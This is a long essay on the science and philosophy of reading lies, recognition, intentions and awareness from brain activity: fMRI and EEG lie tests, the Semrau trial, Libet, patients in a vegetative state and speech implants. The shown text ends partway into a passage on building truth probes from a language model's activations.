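Greely and Wagner's *Reference Guide on Neuroscience*, a chapter in a manual for American judges, describes the two experiments behind the commercial tests. Daniel Langleben's group at the University of Pennsylvania showed playing cards to students in an fMRI scanner and told them to answer truthfully about every card except one. Andrew Kozel's group told people to take either a ring or a watch from a room and then to deny taking either, so that one denial was true and the other false. In both experiments, average brain activity differed between the lies and the truths.

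Two companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, licensed these methods and sold scans to the public. According to Greely and Wagner, No Lie MRI's method seems to derive from the responses of four right-handed male undergraduates. The few researchers who tried to classify individuals generally reported accuracies of 75% to 90%.

An accuracy figure can hide a large number of false alarms. In 2009 Kozel's group published a study that included innocent people. The researchers first gave 36 people the ring-or-watch test and kept the 25 whose lies they had detected. Some of these then committed a mock act of sabotage, and everyone denied it. Using the scans, the researchers identified all nine saboteurs but also wrongly classified ten of the fifteen innocent people as liars. If one person in ten were guilty, a test with these error rates would flag six innocent people for every guilty one.

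The scans may also have been detecting something other than lies. In 2008 Jonathan Hakun and his colleagues had volunteers pick a number and then watch a series of numbers in the scanner. The chosen number produced extra activity both when the volunteers denied having picked it and when they looked at it and said nothing. Matthias Gamer's group had people memorise a banknote and a playing card. Regions that other researchers had linked to lying later responded more to these items than to similar ones, although nobody in the experiment had to lie. In the ring-or-watch test, the thief has handled only one of the two objects, so the scanner may be detecting a memory of the theft or heightened attention.

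Wagner and colleagues report a combined analysis of 23 studies, which found that several brain regions, mostly towards the front, were more active when people lied than when they told the truth. No region was active in all or nearly all of the studies. The regions that recurred also help people plan, pay attention, keep things in mind and hold back a response. A liar usually has to do all of these, but so does an honest witness trying to answer a confusing question carefully.

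People can also fool the test. In 2011 Giorgio Ganis and his colleagues detected every liar in a task involving dates. They then taught participants to move a finger or toe imperceptibly whenever certain irrelevant dates appeared, and accuracy fell to 33%. The movements made those dates significant too, which removed the contrast the test relies on. Practice may have a similar effect without any intention to cheat, and a defendant may have been telling the same story for years. In an early study, memorised lies produced less brain activity than fresh ones in almost every region that distinguished lies from truths.

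### Whether an instructed lie is a lie

The volunteers in most of these experiments said something false because a researcher told them to. They lied by the definition that Cooney and colleagues use for language models, which is making a false statement while believing it to be false. But an actor who says "I have never met this woman" on stage also says something he knows is false, and he isn't lying, because he isn't really asserting it. A student who denies having the five of clubs at a researcher's request is in some ways more like the actor than like a perjurer.

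Like someone telling a real lie, a student who lies on instruction has to remember which card she has, hold back the true answer and give the false one. But she doesn't have to decide whether to deceive anybody, and she has little to fear if she fails. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2022) also object in *The role of conflict processing mechanism in deception responses* that most experiments leave out this risk. An experiment with instructed lies might therefore find the brain activity involved in holding back an answer, but it can't show what a decision to deceive looks like, since the researcher made that decision.

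Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton found a way to study lies that people chose to tell. They told volunteers that the study was about whether people could predict the future, and had them guess coin tosses for money. On some trials the volunteers recorded their guess in advance, but on others they only reported afterwards whether they had guessed correctly, so they could cheat. Since nobody can get much more than half of a long series of tosses right, the researchers classed people who claimed far too many wins as dishonest.

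In the dishonest group, areas at the front of the brain were more active when people had the chance to cheat and claimed a win, and even more active when they admitted a loss. People in the honest group showed no significant effect when they admitted a loss. An examiner who took this activity as a sign of lying would have suspected dishonest people most when they were telling the truth. Those people may have been resisting temptation, or only considering whether to cheat.

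Even in this experiment, the researchers couldn't identify particular lies. Greely and Wagner point out that some of the wins that cheats claimed were real, and the researchers couldn't tell which. Letting volunteers decide whether to lie produces real lies, but researchers may not know when they occur. Researchers would know which statements were false if they decided who lied, but those statements might not be lies.

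### Testing for recognition

The concealed-information test avoids much of this difficulty because it looks for recognition rather than lies. Suppose a killer used a knife with a blue handle and the police have kept this secret. An examiner shows a suspect pictures of six knives, including one with a blue handle, and records the response to each. Someone who knows nothing about the crime should find the blue handle no more interesting than the others.

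This gives the test a great advantage over the scans, because the examiner can estimate its rate of false alarms from its design. An innocent person has about one chance in six of responding most strongly to the right knife. If the examiner asks five such questions about separate details, the chance that an innocent person will respond most strongly to the right item every time is one in 7,776. This calculation assumes that the right answers don't stand out for some other reason, which the examiner can check by trying the questions on people unconnected with the case.

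The older form of the test measures sweating, breathing and heart rate. *Effects of Mood on Psychophysiological Detection of Concealed Information* cites a meta-analysis in which the sweating responses of informed and uninformed people differed by 1.55 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the best cut-off would classify about 78% of people correctly. A later analysis also reported high validity for the P300, an EEG wave that appears roughly a third of a second after someone sees something rare and significant.

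The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Neuroscience* (2025), the successor to Greely and Wagner's chapter, describes a second EEG signal, the N400, which responds to things that don't fit together. An examiner might pair the word "body" with "lake" and then with "basement" to find out where a murderer hid the victim. According to the guide, scientists at first had serious doubts about P300 tests, but some who have tested them independently are now encouraged.

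The test has its own weaknesses. A guilty person may pass because he never noticed the detail being tested, such as the handle of the knife. *An EEG Dataset of Neural Signatures in a Competitive Two-Player Game* lists false alarms among innocent people who have learned details of the crime, and countermeasures such as concentrating on irrelevant items. In a newer version, the items flash by so fast that people have little time to control their attention. *Breakthrough percepts of familiar faces* reports that participants couldn't beat this version when the items were names, though researchers had yet to confirm the result for faces.

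A recognition response can also reflect a mistaken belief rather than knowledge. Jesse Rissman and his colleagues scanned people who were trying to remember which faces they had seen before. When people wrongly thought they had seen a face, their brain activity was much like it was when they recognized one correctly.

Danaher (2018), in *Brain-based lie detection and the mereological fallacy*, argues that Pardo and Patterson focus too much on fMRI and too little on these better-established EEG methods, and that their philosophical objections have much less force against EEG. He is right about the objections, because an examiner can treat the response to the blue knife as a symptom of recognition without saying that the suspect's brain knows anything.

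Danaher also wants critics to compare brain-based tests with the existing ways of judging witnesses. The tests compare well with watching a witness's face, since people who try to spot liars do barely better than chance. But a jury also hears other witnesses and sees documents, and a court would need to know what a test could add to that evidence.

### The scans of Lorne Semrau

The best-known attempt to use fMRI lie detection in court concerned a defendant's intentions. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, ran two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi. Prosecutors accused him of billing public health insurance under codes that paid more than the work justified. He said that the codes were confusing and that he had acted in good faith. In *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, Judge Stranch (2012) recounts that Semrau's lawyer asked Steven Laken, the head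 of Cephos, to test whether Semrau was telling the truth.

Laken scanned Semrau twice on 30 December 2009. The questions included "Did you bill CPT Code 99312 to cheat or defraud Medicare?", and Semrau read on a screen each time whether to lie or to answer truthfully. Laken concluded that Semrau was not being deceptive in the first scan, about the billing codes, but was in the second, about charges for another kind of test. Semrau had complained of tiredness, so Laken shortened the questions and scanned him again two weeks later, this time with the result "not deceptive".

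Laken had to explain why the court should trust the third scan and not the second. He testified that the method had "a huge false positive problem", and that in one study it had identified only 6% of truthful people as truthful. He wrote in his report that a positive result in someone who claims to be telling the truth is accurate only 6% of the time. This treats the proportion of truthful people whom the test clears as the probability that a person who fails it is lying, the same error as in the worked example above. Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified for the other side, told the court that Laken's data did not justify his claim.

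After a hearing in May 2010, magistrate judge Tu Pham recommended excluding the scans. He accepted that researchers could test the method and had published on it in peer-reviewed journals. However, nobody knew its error rate outside the laboratory, Laken had followed no recognised procedure in scanning Semrau a third time, and scientists did not generally accept the method. Semrau, at 63, was also older than the people in Laken's studies, who were between 18 and 50. The jury convicted him on three counts of fraud, and in September 2012 the appeals court upheld the conviction and the exclusion of the scans.

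Laken conceded two points that would matter even if the method were far more accurate. He agreed that his result covered all the answers together, so Semrau could have lied when answering some of the most important questions. He also agreed that a scan shows only whether someone believes what he is saying during the test, not what he was thinking at the time of the events. If Semrau had cheated in 2003 and persuaded himself by 2009 that he hadn't, a perfect lie detector would have cleared him. The jury had to decide what he intended in 2003, and inferred it partly from how his billing changed after an audit, a cut in fees and a subpoena.

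Stranch adds that real cases offer no good way to check the method, because often only the defendant knows whether he is lying. Researchers could partly get around this by testing people whose guilt or innocence other evidence later establishes, but those cases might not be typical.

Judges in Brooklyn in 2010 and Maryland in 2012 also refused to admit fMRI lie detection. The National Academies' 2025 guide reports no known attempt to introduce it in an American court since then. EEG tests have had more success. An Iowa court admitted one at a hearing in 2001, and police in India have used them since 2003. BBC Science Focus' *Could we see brain scanners used in criminal cases?* describes how, in 2008, an Indian court sentenced the student Aditi Sharma to life imprisonment for murder, with an EEG test as key evidence. Two years later India's Supreme Court ruled that the police may not force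 anyone to take such a test.

### Libet's urge to move

Studies of intention look more promising in one respect, because the volunteers have no reason to hide anything. In Libet's experiments, volunteers watched a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds, flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, and reported where the spot had been when they first wanted to move. EEG electrodes recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that precedes voluntary movements. On average, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but the volunteers reported first wanting to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain starts to produce an action before the person is aware of wanting to act.

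Libet measured an average voltage and recorded volunteers' reports of an urge. The volunteers had formed the intention to flex their wrists earlier, when they agreed to take part and understood what to do. They only had to choose when to do it, and they had no reason to prefer one moment to another. Most intentions that matter in court involve more than an arbitrary choice of timing.

Another weakness of Libet's method is that he aligned his recordings to the moment of movement and averaged the activity before it. This showed what usually came before a movement, but not how often the same build-up occurred without one. He therefore could not estimate the probability of a movement given the signal.

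In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered a rival explanation. Brain activity drifts up and down at random. Suppose someone who has agreed to move at a time of their choosing does so when this drift crosses a threshold. Every movement will then follow an upward drift, and the average of many recordings will show a smooth rise, even though nothing had determined half a second earlier that the person would move. A computer model based on this idea reproduced the shape of the readiness potential.

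The researchers also interrupted volunteers with clicks at unpredictable moments and asked them to respond as fast as possible. The fastest responses tended to follow a similar build-up, although nobody could have been preparing for that particular click. If Schurger and his colleagues are right, the early part of Libet's signal is random fluctuation rather than an intention. The model's success doesn't rule out preparation, but it removes the main reason for thinking that Libet had recorded a decision.

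### Choices decoded in advance

In 2008 Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and their colleagues asked fourteen volunteers in an fMRI scanner to press a left or right button whenever they liked, and to report which letter had been on a screen when they made up their minds. A program could predict the button from activity near the front of the brain about seven seconds before the reported decision. It was right about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

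This is too weak to show that the brain had already decided. Someone who knows that her friend often orders the fish can predict his choice with better than even odds before he has opened the menu or formed any intention. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska later reported that, in similar tasks, a program given only people's previous choices could predict the next one about as well. People who try to choose at random tend to switch too often, so the brain activity may have carried information about the volunteer's previous choice.

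A 2007 experiment by Haynes and his colleagues comes closer to finding an intention. Eight people secretly chose whether to add or subtract two numbers they had not yet seen. After a delay of several seconds the numbers appeared, followed by a screen with four possible answers in unpredictable positions. The volunteers couldn't work out the answer or prepare a finger movement during the delay, so neither could explain a difference in brain activity between the two choices. A program trained on activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, identified the choice up to 71% of the time.

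These volunteers had intentions. Each chose to add or subtract, kept to that choice for several seconds, and later gave an answer that showed which it was. But the researchers knew about these intentions from the instructions and the answers, and they used the answers to label the scans. The program only had to tell the two groups of scans apart. It might have done so by detecting that a volunteer was silently repeating "minus", or felt that subtraction was harder. Someone who merely wondered what subtracting would be like might produce the same pattern, and the program would still have to classify it as one choice or the other. The experiment shows that brain activity during the delay carried information about what a volunteer intended, but it doesn't show what distinguishes an intention to subtract from a thought about subtraction.

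### Whether the brain uses what a scientist can decode

The philosophers J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein reject the assumption that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. The decoding program may pick up differences in activity that don't affect the rest of the brain. Similarly, a detective may be able to use the mud on a burglar's boots to work out which field he crossed, even though the burglar doesn't use the mud to find his way home.

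Heemskerk (2025) gives an example of how this could happen in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second when an animal sees green and 100 times when it sees blue, but the cells that receive its signals respond to any rate above 50 as if it were 50. A scientist with an electrode could use this neuron's firing rate to tell which colour the animal was looking at, but the rest of the animal's brain could not.

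In 2018, Tijl Grootswagers and his colleagues found that only some of the information they could decode from people's brain activity was related to how those people then responded. Researchers could look for patterns that predict behaviour, and Ritchie and his colleagues accept that a connection with behaviour is valuable evidence. They don't think it is enough, because a pattern can accompany a response without helping to produce it. They think researchers would also need a plausible account of how the rest of the brain uses the pattern. These concerns matter to anyone who claims that the decoded pattern is what the person believes or intends, but they matter little to an examiner who only wants a reliable indicator.

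### Content as a convenient gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan goes further and argues that attributing content to brain states is never part of a neuroscientific explanation proper. On her view, a scientist explains how an animal recognises faces by saying which mathematical function its neurons compute, how they compute it, and what in the environment normally accompanies their activity. When the scientist adds that a neuron "represents a face", she is offering a gloss that relates the theory to her readers' interests. The neuron might respond equally well to two dots above a curved line, and the theory doesn't require her to say that it represents one rather than the other.

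Heemskerk accepts Egan's standards for a real explanation but argues that some research meets them. His example is a 2017 study in which Le Chang and Doris Tsao recorded from neurons in macaques. They described each face with 50 numbers, half for the shape and position of its features and half for its appearance apart from shape, such as skin texture. Each neuron's response depended on a weighted sum of these numbers. All the neurons therefore did the same kind of calculation, but the largest weights were on shape for some neurons and on appearance for others. Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao could distinguish the two types of neuron only by their content.

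Egan could reply that neurons with different weights compute different functions. Heemskerk answers that a list of weights explains nothing until we know which feature of a face each weight goes with. That is true, but Egan already allows the theory to mention what normally accompanies a neuron's activity. Heemskerk's stronger argument is that we should attribute to a neuron only the information that the rest of the brain can extract from it. This narrows the possible contents for reasons unrelated to what readers find interesting. He admits, though, that when Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces from about 200 neurons, they mainly showed what they themselves could decode, and only proposed that the monkey's brain does something similar.

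Heemskerk also limits his defence to contents that scientists have defined precisely enough to vary in an experiment, and he agrees with Egan that saying these neurons represent "faces" is only a gloss. By that test, "intends to subtract" is still a gloss on the pattern that Haynes and his colleagues found, though it may be a good description of the person.

### Hermann and the faculties of the mind

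Successful decoding may not even show that researchers have divided up the mind correctly. In *The Legend of Hermann the Cognitive Neuroscientist*, Gessell (2021) imagines a researcher who secretly believes that Immanuel Kant worked out the true psychology in the 1780s. Hermann scans people while they consider propositions and finds the regions responsible for Kant's faculty of judgement. He then finds separate areas for the kinds of judgement that Kant distinguished, and supports his findings with behavioural experiments. His statistics are impeccable, and his colleagues can't explain why their own concepts are better supported than his.

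Gessell says this is a different problem from reverse inference, because more data would not solve it. Brains are always active, so a researcher who compares two tasks will nearly always find some difference, and can name it after whatever he thinks the tasks involve. Programs that search for structure in unlabeled brain data have the same problem, since somebody still has to name the networks they find. Gessell concludes that we should treat psychological concepts as useful tools and not assume that any one set of them is the true one.

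His argument goes too far if it means that brain data can never count against a concept. If Hermann sorted his tasks by a distinction that made no difference to how people did them, a program trained on some people's brain data would fail on other people's. But if the program succeeds, we learn only that the tasks differ in some consistent way. Considering a proposition differs from staring at a blank screen, whether or not there is a faculty of judgement.

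Lying is a less doubtful category than Kant's faculties, because letters, bank records and confessions already show that people lie. Hermann's problem is more serious for claims about a "deception network" or a region that stores intentions. The brain regions that recur in studies of lying might handle deception in particular, or difficult answers of every kind. To find out, researchers would have to compare easy lies with difficult truths.

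## Evidence from patients who answer questions with brain activity

Some people with severe brain injuries open their eyes, sleep and wake, but never respond to anything anyone says. Doctors have long called this the vegetative state, though many now prefer "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome". If such a patient can still think, her behaviour won't show it, which makes her the hardest case for Pardo and Patterson's view that behaviour takes precedence over brain scans. Her doctors may have only the scan, whereas police questioning a suspect who denies recognising a knife can compare the scan with his denial, other witnesses' accounts and perhaps some documents.

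### The woman who imagined playing tennis

In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his team reported on a 23-year-old woman whose doctors had diagnosed a vegetative state after a road accident. They put her in an fMRI scanner and asked her either to imagine playing tennis or walking through her house, for 30 seconds at a time, or to relax. After the tennis instruction, activity rose in the supplementary motor area, which helps people plan movements. After the house instruction, it rose in areas that people use to find their way around. Her responses were statistically indistinguishable from those of 12 healthy volunteers. Owen's team concluded that she was conscious, had understood the instructions and had decided to cooperate.

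Nachev and Husain (2007), in *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, replied that the words alone might have triggered the activity, since hearing about an action can activate areas involved in performing it, even without awareness. They suggested comparing "imagine playing tennis" with "do not imagine playing tennis", because both mention tennis but only someone who understood them would respond differently to each. They also denied that the woman had shown any decision, because the experiment could not have revealed a refusal. If her brain had not responded, Owen's team would have concluded that she was unaware.

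In *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007) answered that automatic responses to words last a few seconds and occur in areas that process words. The woman's responses lasted the full 30 seconds, until she heard the instruction to rest, and occurred in areas that people use for the two kinds of imagining. The team also found no sustained activity when they scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without being told to imagine them.

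This is good evidence that the word "tennis" doesn't sustain a response in a healthy brain for half a minute. But it comes from one volunteer, and an injured brain might keep responding after a healthy brain would stop. The team also didn't test the instruction not to imagine tennis.

### Nachev and Hacker's critique

Parashkev Nachev then wrote a longer critique with Peter Hacker, whose views on brains and persons influenced Pardo and Patterson. In *Covert cognition in the persistent vegetative state*, Nachev and Hacker (2010) first object that Owen's team relied on a reverse inference, from a pattern of brain activity to the imagining that usually accompanies it. The supplementary motor area is also active when people perform, watch others perform, or hold back from performing all sorts of actions.

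Nachev and Hacker accept that if we already know that someone is doing one of two tasks, we may be able to tell which from the pattern of brain activity. Owen's team knew that the healthy volunteers were doing one of the tasks, but they were trying to find out whether the patient was doing anything at all.

Owen's team could say they were only inferring the best explanation, as we do when we see wet grass and conclude that it has rained. Nachev and Hacker reply that we know what usually makes grass wet, whereas nobody knows how often a vegetative patient's brain produces such patterns without any thought. We can't learn this from healthy people, because an injury may destroy one ability and spare another, or may leave the brain activity intact without the mental activity that used to go with it.

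They give an example of such a separation. After damage to the parietal lobe, some patients can see an object on one side when it appears alone, but don't notice it when another object appears on the other side. Scans still show strong activity in the visual areas that respond to the unnoticed object. If these patients had been unable to speak, someone who reasoned like Owen's team would have concluded that they saw the object.

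The example shows that a damaged brain can still produce a normal-looking response without the perception that usually goes with it. But those visual areas were responding to something in front of the patient's eyes. A patient imagining tennis has to sustain the brain activity for half a minute with no ball or racket in sight, and nobody has shown that a damaged brain can do this without understanding the request.

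Another of Nachev and Hacker's arguments is weaker. Suppose doctors ask a patient to move her hand and see the brain activity that normally accompanies hand movement, but the hand stays still. The doctors would conclude that this activity doesn't prove that a hand is moving. Nachev and Hacker say that, likewise, the activity that normally accompanies imagining a movement doesn't prove that the patient is imagining one, except that nobody can see that the imagining isn't taking place. However, the doctors would also wonder whether the patient was trying to move her hand. Paralysed people who can still communicate say they are trying to move when such activity occurs, and engineers have built working speech implants on that basis.

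Nachev and Hacker also argue that nobody could check a test for thought in patients who never show any behavior, because there would be nothing to check it against. That is true while a patient remains unresponsive, but some patients recover. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a woman who failed a similar test and later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it. Her memory may have been unreliable, but doctors could collect many such reports and compare them with the scans.

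### Yes and no

Martin Monti, Owen and their colleagues published a larger study of 54 patients in February 2010. Of these, 23 had been diagnosed as vegetative and 31 as minimally conscious, a state in which people show some signs of awareness, but not consistently. Five patients, four of them from the vegetative group, produced the right patterns when asked to imagine tennis or a familiar place. When doctors examined the five again, they found some sign of awareness in three.

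The researchers then asked one of the four patients yes-or-no questions, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. They asked him to imagine playing tennis for one answer and moving around a familiar place for the other. Sixteen healthy volunteers had already answered three questions each this way, and the researchers had read all 48 answers correctly from the scans. The patient answered five of six questions correctly, although nobody managed to communicate with him at the bedside. For the sixth question, the scan showed almost no activity in the relevant areas.

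This experiment meets several of the earlier objections. The researchers cued every response with the same neutral word, "answer", so the cue could not have triggered the correct pattern. The patient also produced different patterns for different questions, which is some evidence of the choice that Nachev and Husain had found missing.

Luck is a serious worry. Someone tossing a coin for each answer would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting five out of five right. If we count the missing answer as a failure, the chance of getting at least five out of six right is 7 in 64, or about 11%. Nachev and Hacker warn that ruling out chance with yes-or-no answers takes a long series of questions, whereas a patient is very unlikely to spell out even one long word by accident.

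### The Reverse Turing Test

Nachev and Hacker think that brain activity could show what an unresponsive patient can do, if the patient used it to communicate. The journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, whom a stroke had left almost completely paralysed, dictated a book by blinking one eye, and nobody doubted that he could think clearly. They say we would draw the same conclusion if he had dictated the same book by changing his brain activity.

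They propose a "Reverse Turing Test" to judge how much a patient's messages show about the patient's abilities. In Alan Turing's original 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In the reverse version, the messages come from a person whose abilities are unknown, and the judge asks whether a simple program could have produced them. Bauby's book easily passes this test, but if a simple program could have produced a patient's messages, we should credit the patient only with the minimal abilities those messages require.

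Their paper was accepted a week before Monti's study appeared, but they already consider a patient who correctly answers six simple questions about past events. They say that a simple program could do as well, so the answers wouldn't show that the patient had a normal mind in a paralysed body. They also imagine a patient who can only repeat the last activity he heard mentioned, until he hears another instruction. This patient would have produced the same scans as the woman in Owen's experiment, but they would no more call him conscious than a keyboard with sticky keys.

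To answer, Monti's patient had to understand the question, recall his father's name, compare it with the name he heard, and remember which kind of imagining meant yes. A program could match his answers only if somebody had given it the facts about his family. He had learned those facts before his injury and still had them, which is most of what people mean by remembering. Nachev and Hacker could accept this, since they allow us to credit a patient with whatever abilities the answers require. They object to inferring a full mental life from these few answers, and to treating "conscious" and "unconscious" as the only possible results. They want doctors to list what each patient can and can't do.

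Answering in code also makes mistakes hard to interpret. If a patient gives the wrong name for his father, he may have forgotten the name or confused the signals for yes and no. If he could also speak, we could find out which. Monti's patient didn't answer the sixth question, and nobody could tell whether he didn't know the answer, had fallen asleep or had decided not to reply.

A later case comes closer to Bauby's. In 2022 Ujwal Chaudhary and his colleagues described a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, who could no longer move his eyes reliably. Surgeons placed electrodes in his brain, and he learned to raise or lower the pitch of a tone by changing how fast some of his neurons fired. He used high and low tones to choose letters, at about one a minute. On many days he produced nothing intelligible, but on others he asked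 for particular foods and loud music, and sent messages to his young son. His doctors already had good reason to think his mind was intact, because he had communicated with his eyes until shortly before. Nobody could assume this about a patient in a vegetative state, but if such a patient wrote similar messages, few people would ask for further proof.

### One patient in four

Doctors call it cognitive motor dissociation when a patient follows commands in a brain test but not at the bedside. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* separates this from cases in which a patient's brain responds to speech, such as a story in a familiar voice, without evidence that the patient is following an instruction or processing the speech consciously.

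*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of the condition. Six centres in several countries tested 353 adults between 2006 and 2023. Examiners who didn't know the results of the brain tests assessed each patient at the bedside, within a week of an fMRI test, an EEG test or both. The instructions in the brain tests included imagining playing tennis or opening and closing a hand. Of the 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) did so in at least one brain test.

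Hawkins applies this figure to patients with a diagnosis of unresponsive wakefulness. But the 241 patients also included people who showed some awareness, for example by following an object with their eyes, and this group passed more often. Going by the percentages Bodien and colleagues give, about 28 of the roughly 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state passed, or one in five.

The other 112 patients had all followed commands or spoken intelligibly, or had gone beyond that stage, yet only 43 (38%) passed a brain test. A failed test is therefore very weak evidence that a patient can't understand. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the tests require more memory and sustained attention than a request to squeeze someone's hand. The tests also use strict statistical thresholds to avoid false passes, so they miss some patients who could follow commands.

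The two percentages are hard to reconcile. If, in both groups, the tests detected 38% of the people who could follow commands, and nobody passed by mistake, then about two-thirds of the unresponsive patients could follow commands. Perhaps that many could, or perhaps patients with clear minds and damaged movement find the tests easier than patients who can squeeze a hand but soon lose concentration. Some patients may also have passed by mistake, particularly since those with two tests needed to pass only one.

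The fMRI and EEG results agreed barely more than chance would predict, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If both tests detected the same lasting ability, patients who passed one should have passed the other more often than they did, even if each test missed many people. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may vary from day to day, or that the tests may measure different things. The proportion who passed also ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, although the centres used different methods and recruited different patients.

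Doctors have a practical reason to use the tests anyway, because the results may help predict recovery. In 2019 Jan Claassen and his colleagues reported that, a year later, 44% of unresponsive patients who had passed an EEG test could manage without a carer for at least eight hours a day, compared with 14% of those who had failed. Nachev and Hacker had accepted that brain activity might predict recovery, but thought this was a separate question from whether the patient was following instructions at the time. The activity might be a sign of a less damaged brain.

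In 2024, according to Bodien and colleagues, some international guidelines supported testing while others called for more research first. By 2026, according to Hawkins, many professional societies recommended routine testing. She also thinks doctors should presume that unresponsive patients are conscious, whatever the scan shows. That is sensible advice when a patient fails the test, because many patients who can follow commands fail it. Nachev and Hacker point out that a false pass also does harm, for example to a family who agreed to end treatment and later come to believe that their relative was aware.

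### Whether brain activity can be behaviour

Robins and Craver used Monti's study against Pardo and Patterson, arguing that a man who can't move or speak shows through his brain activity that he knows his father's name. Pardo and Patterson answered that a person who deliberately changes his brain activity to reply to a question is behaving, and that this behaviour is what shows his knowledge.

This answer follows from something that followers of Wittgenstein already accepted, although it looks like a convenient way to avoid a counterexample by counting anything that reveals knowledge as behaviour. Nachev and Hacker say that a person can gesture with an artificial hand or speak through a synthesiser, and that we can spell just as well in an email as in handwriting. A scanner that turns imagined tennis into "yes" is another such device. The activity means "yes" because the patient and the researchers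 agreed that it would. The researchers could equally have chosen tennis for "no", so nobody could discover the activity's meaning by studying the patient's brain alone.

Pardo and Patterson can count the patient's replies as behaviour and still treat the evidence from lie detectors and decoded intentions as mere symptoms. A suspect's brain responds to the blue knife whether or not he wants it to, and he isn't telling the examiner anything. The volunteers in Haynes's experiment who secretly chose to add or subtract intended to do a sum, but they didn't produce their brain patterns to tell anyone which they had chosen. The ability argument also still holds, because the patient's answer is correct only if his father really has that name.

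Doctors can see someone blink and then ask whether he meant to. With an unresponsive patient, they must use the scan to find out whether he is doing anything deliberately at all. Calling the woman's response in Owen's experiment behaviour assumes that she understood the instruction, which Nachev and Hacker dispute. The rule that behaviour takes precedence over brain scans can't help here, because nobody knows whether there is any behaviour until they have interpreted the scan.

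Robins and Craver are therefore right on the practical question. Brain evidence can reveal that a person knows something when nothing else does, and Pardo and Patterson's answer explains why without making the scan any less necessary. It doesn't follow that knowledge is a state of the brain, just as it doesn't follow from Bauby's blinks revealing what he knew that his knowledge was in his eyelid.

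### Attempted speech and inner speech

Speech implants illustrate the difference between using brain activity to communicate and merely making it easier to observe. In 2024, Nicholas Card and his colleagues described a man with ALS whose speech was almost impossible to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in areas of his brain that control speech. When he tried to talk, a computer turned the recorded activity into words and read them aloud in a voice like his old one. The system got about 97% of words right with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and he used it to talk to his family, friends and colleagues.

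This man was trying to say the words and could object if the computer got them wrong, so nobody would say that it had discovered his thoughts against his will. In 2025 Maitreyee Wairagkar and her colleagues went further with an implant that turned attempted speech directly into sound, almost without delay, so that its user could stress a word or raise his pitch at the end of a question. Nachev and Hacker had given ironic tone as an example of something a patient could never convey by blinking.

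Inner speech is different, because people talk to themselves without meaning anyone to hear. Also in 2025, Erin Kunz and her colleagues studied four people with severe paralysis who had electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. A computer could decode sentences as the volunteers silently imagined saying them, though with many more mistakes than for attempted speech. At best, it got about 74% of words right with a large vocabulary. These volunteers were cooperating, so their inner speech was still a way of answering the researchers.

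In another task, Kunz's team asked the volunteers to count coloured shapes on a screen, without telling them to say the numbers to themselves. The computer could still pick up traces of number words. Pardo and Patterson can't call this behaviour in the way that Monti's patient was behaving, because the volunteers weren't using the words to communicate. They can reasonably call it a symptom, since the researchers trained the computer on words that they had asked the volunteers to say or imagine. But this symptom includes words, much like the V-waves in Putnam's story. The method is still far from general mind reading. When the researchers asked open questions to prompt freer thoughts, the computer produced mostly nonsense.

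Kunz's team also found that, although the patterns for attempted and inner speech were very similar, one component differed depending on whether the person was trying to speak aloud. They could train an implant to ignore inner speech, or to decode it only after the user had silently said a password. They chose "chitty chitty bang bang", which people rarely think by accident, and the computer recognised it more than 98% of the time. The password was meant to protect privacy, but it also lets the user decide when inner speech counts as saying something.

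Without such a safeguard, a better decoder might one day reveal words that a person never meant to share. A court would still have to be careful about what it inferred from those words. A defendant who silently says "I was at home all evening" may be remembering the evening, rehearsing a lie or repeating what his lawyer has just told him.

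## Evidence from reading beliefs off a language model's activations

Kunz's team could train a computer to recognise inner speech because their volunteers agreed to imagine particular words. AI researchers can't rely on a language model to believe something on request, so they give it sentences that are plainly true or plainly false, assume that it can usually distinguish them, and look for a corresponding difference in its activations.

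### Building a truth probe

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) starts with 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." Half are true, labelled 1, and half are false, labelled 0. The researchers run each sentence through a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and choose one of its 32 layers. From that layer they copy the 4,096 numbers for the final full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence.

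The probe turns these numbers into a probability that the sentence is true:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations for one sentence, μ is the average list for the training sentences, and w is a list of 4,096 weights, one for each activation. The expression w · (h − μ) is the sum of each activation's difference from its average multiplied by its weight. The function σ converts this total into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1. A sentence whose activations were 1.5 and 0.5 above average would get a total of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92. A sentence whose first activation was 1 below average and whose second was 0.4 above would get a total of −2.4 and a probability of 0.08.

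The researchers train the probe on 1,116 of the sentences, adjusting its weights until its probabilities come close to the labels, and then test it on the other 478. If each list of activations is treated as a point in space, the weights define what researchers call a truth direction, and true sentences lie further along it than false ones.

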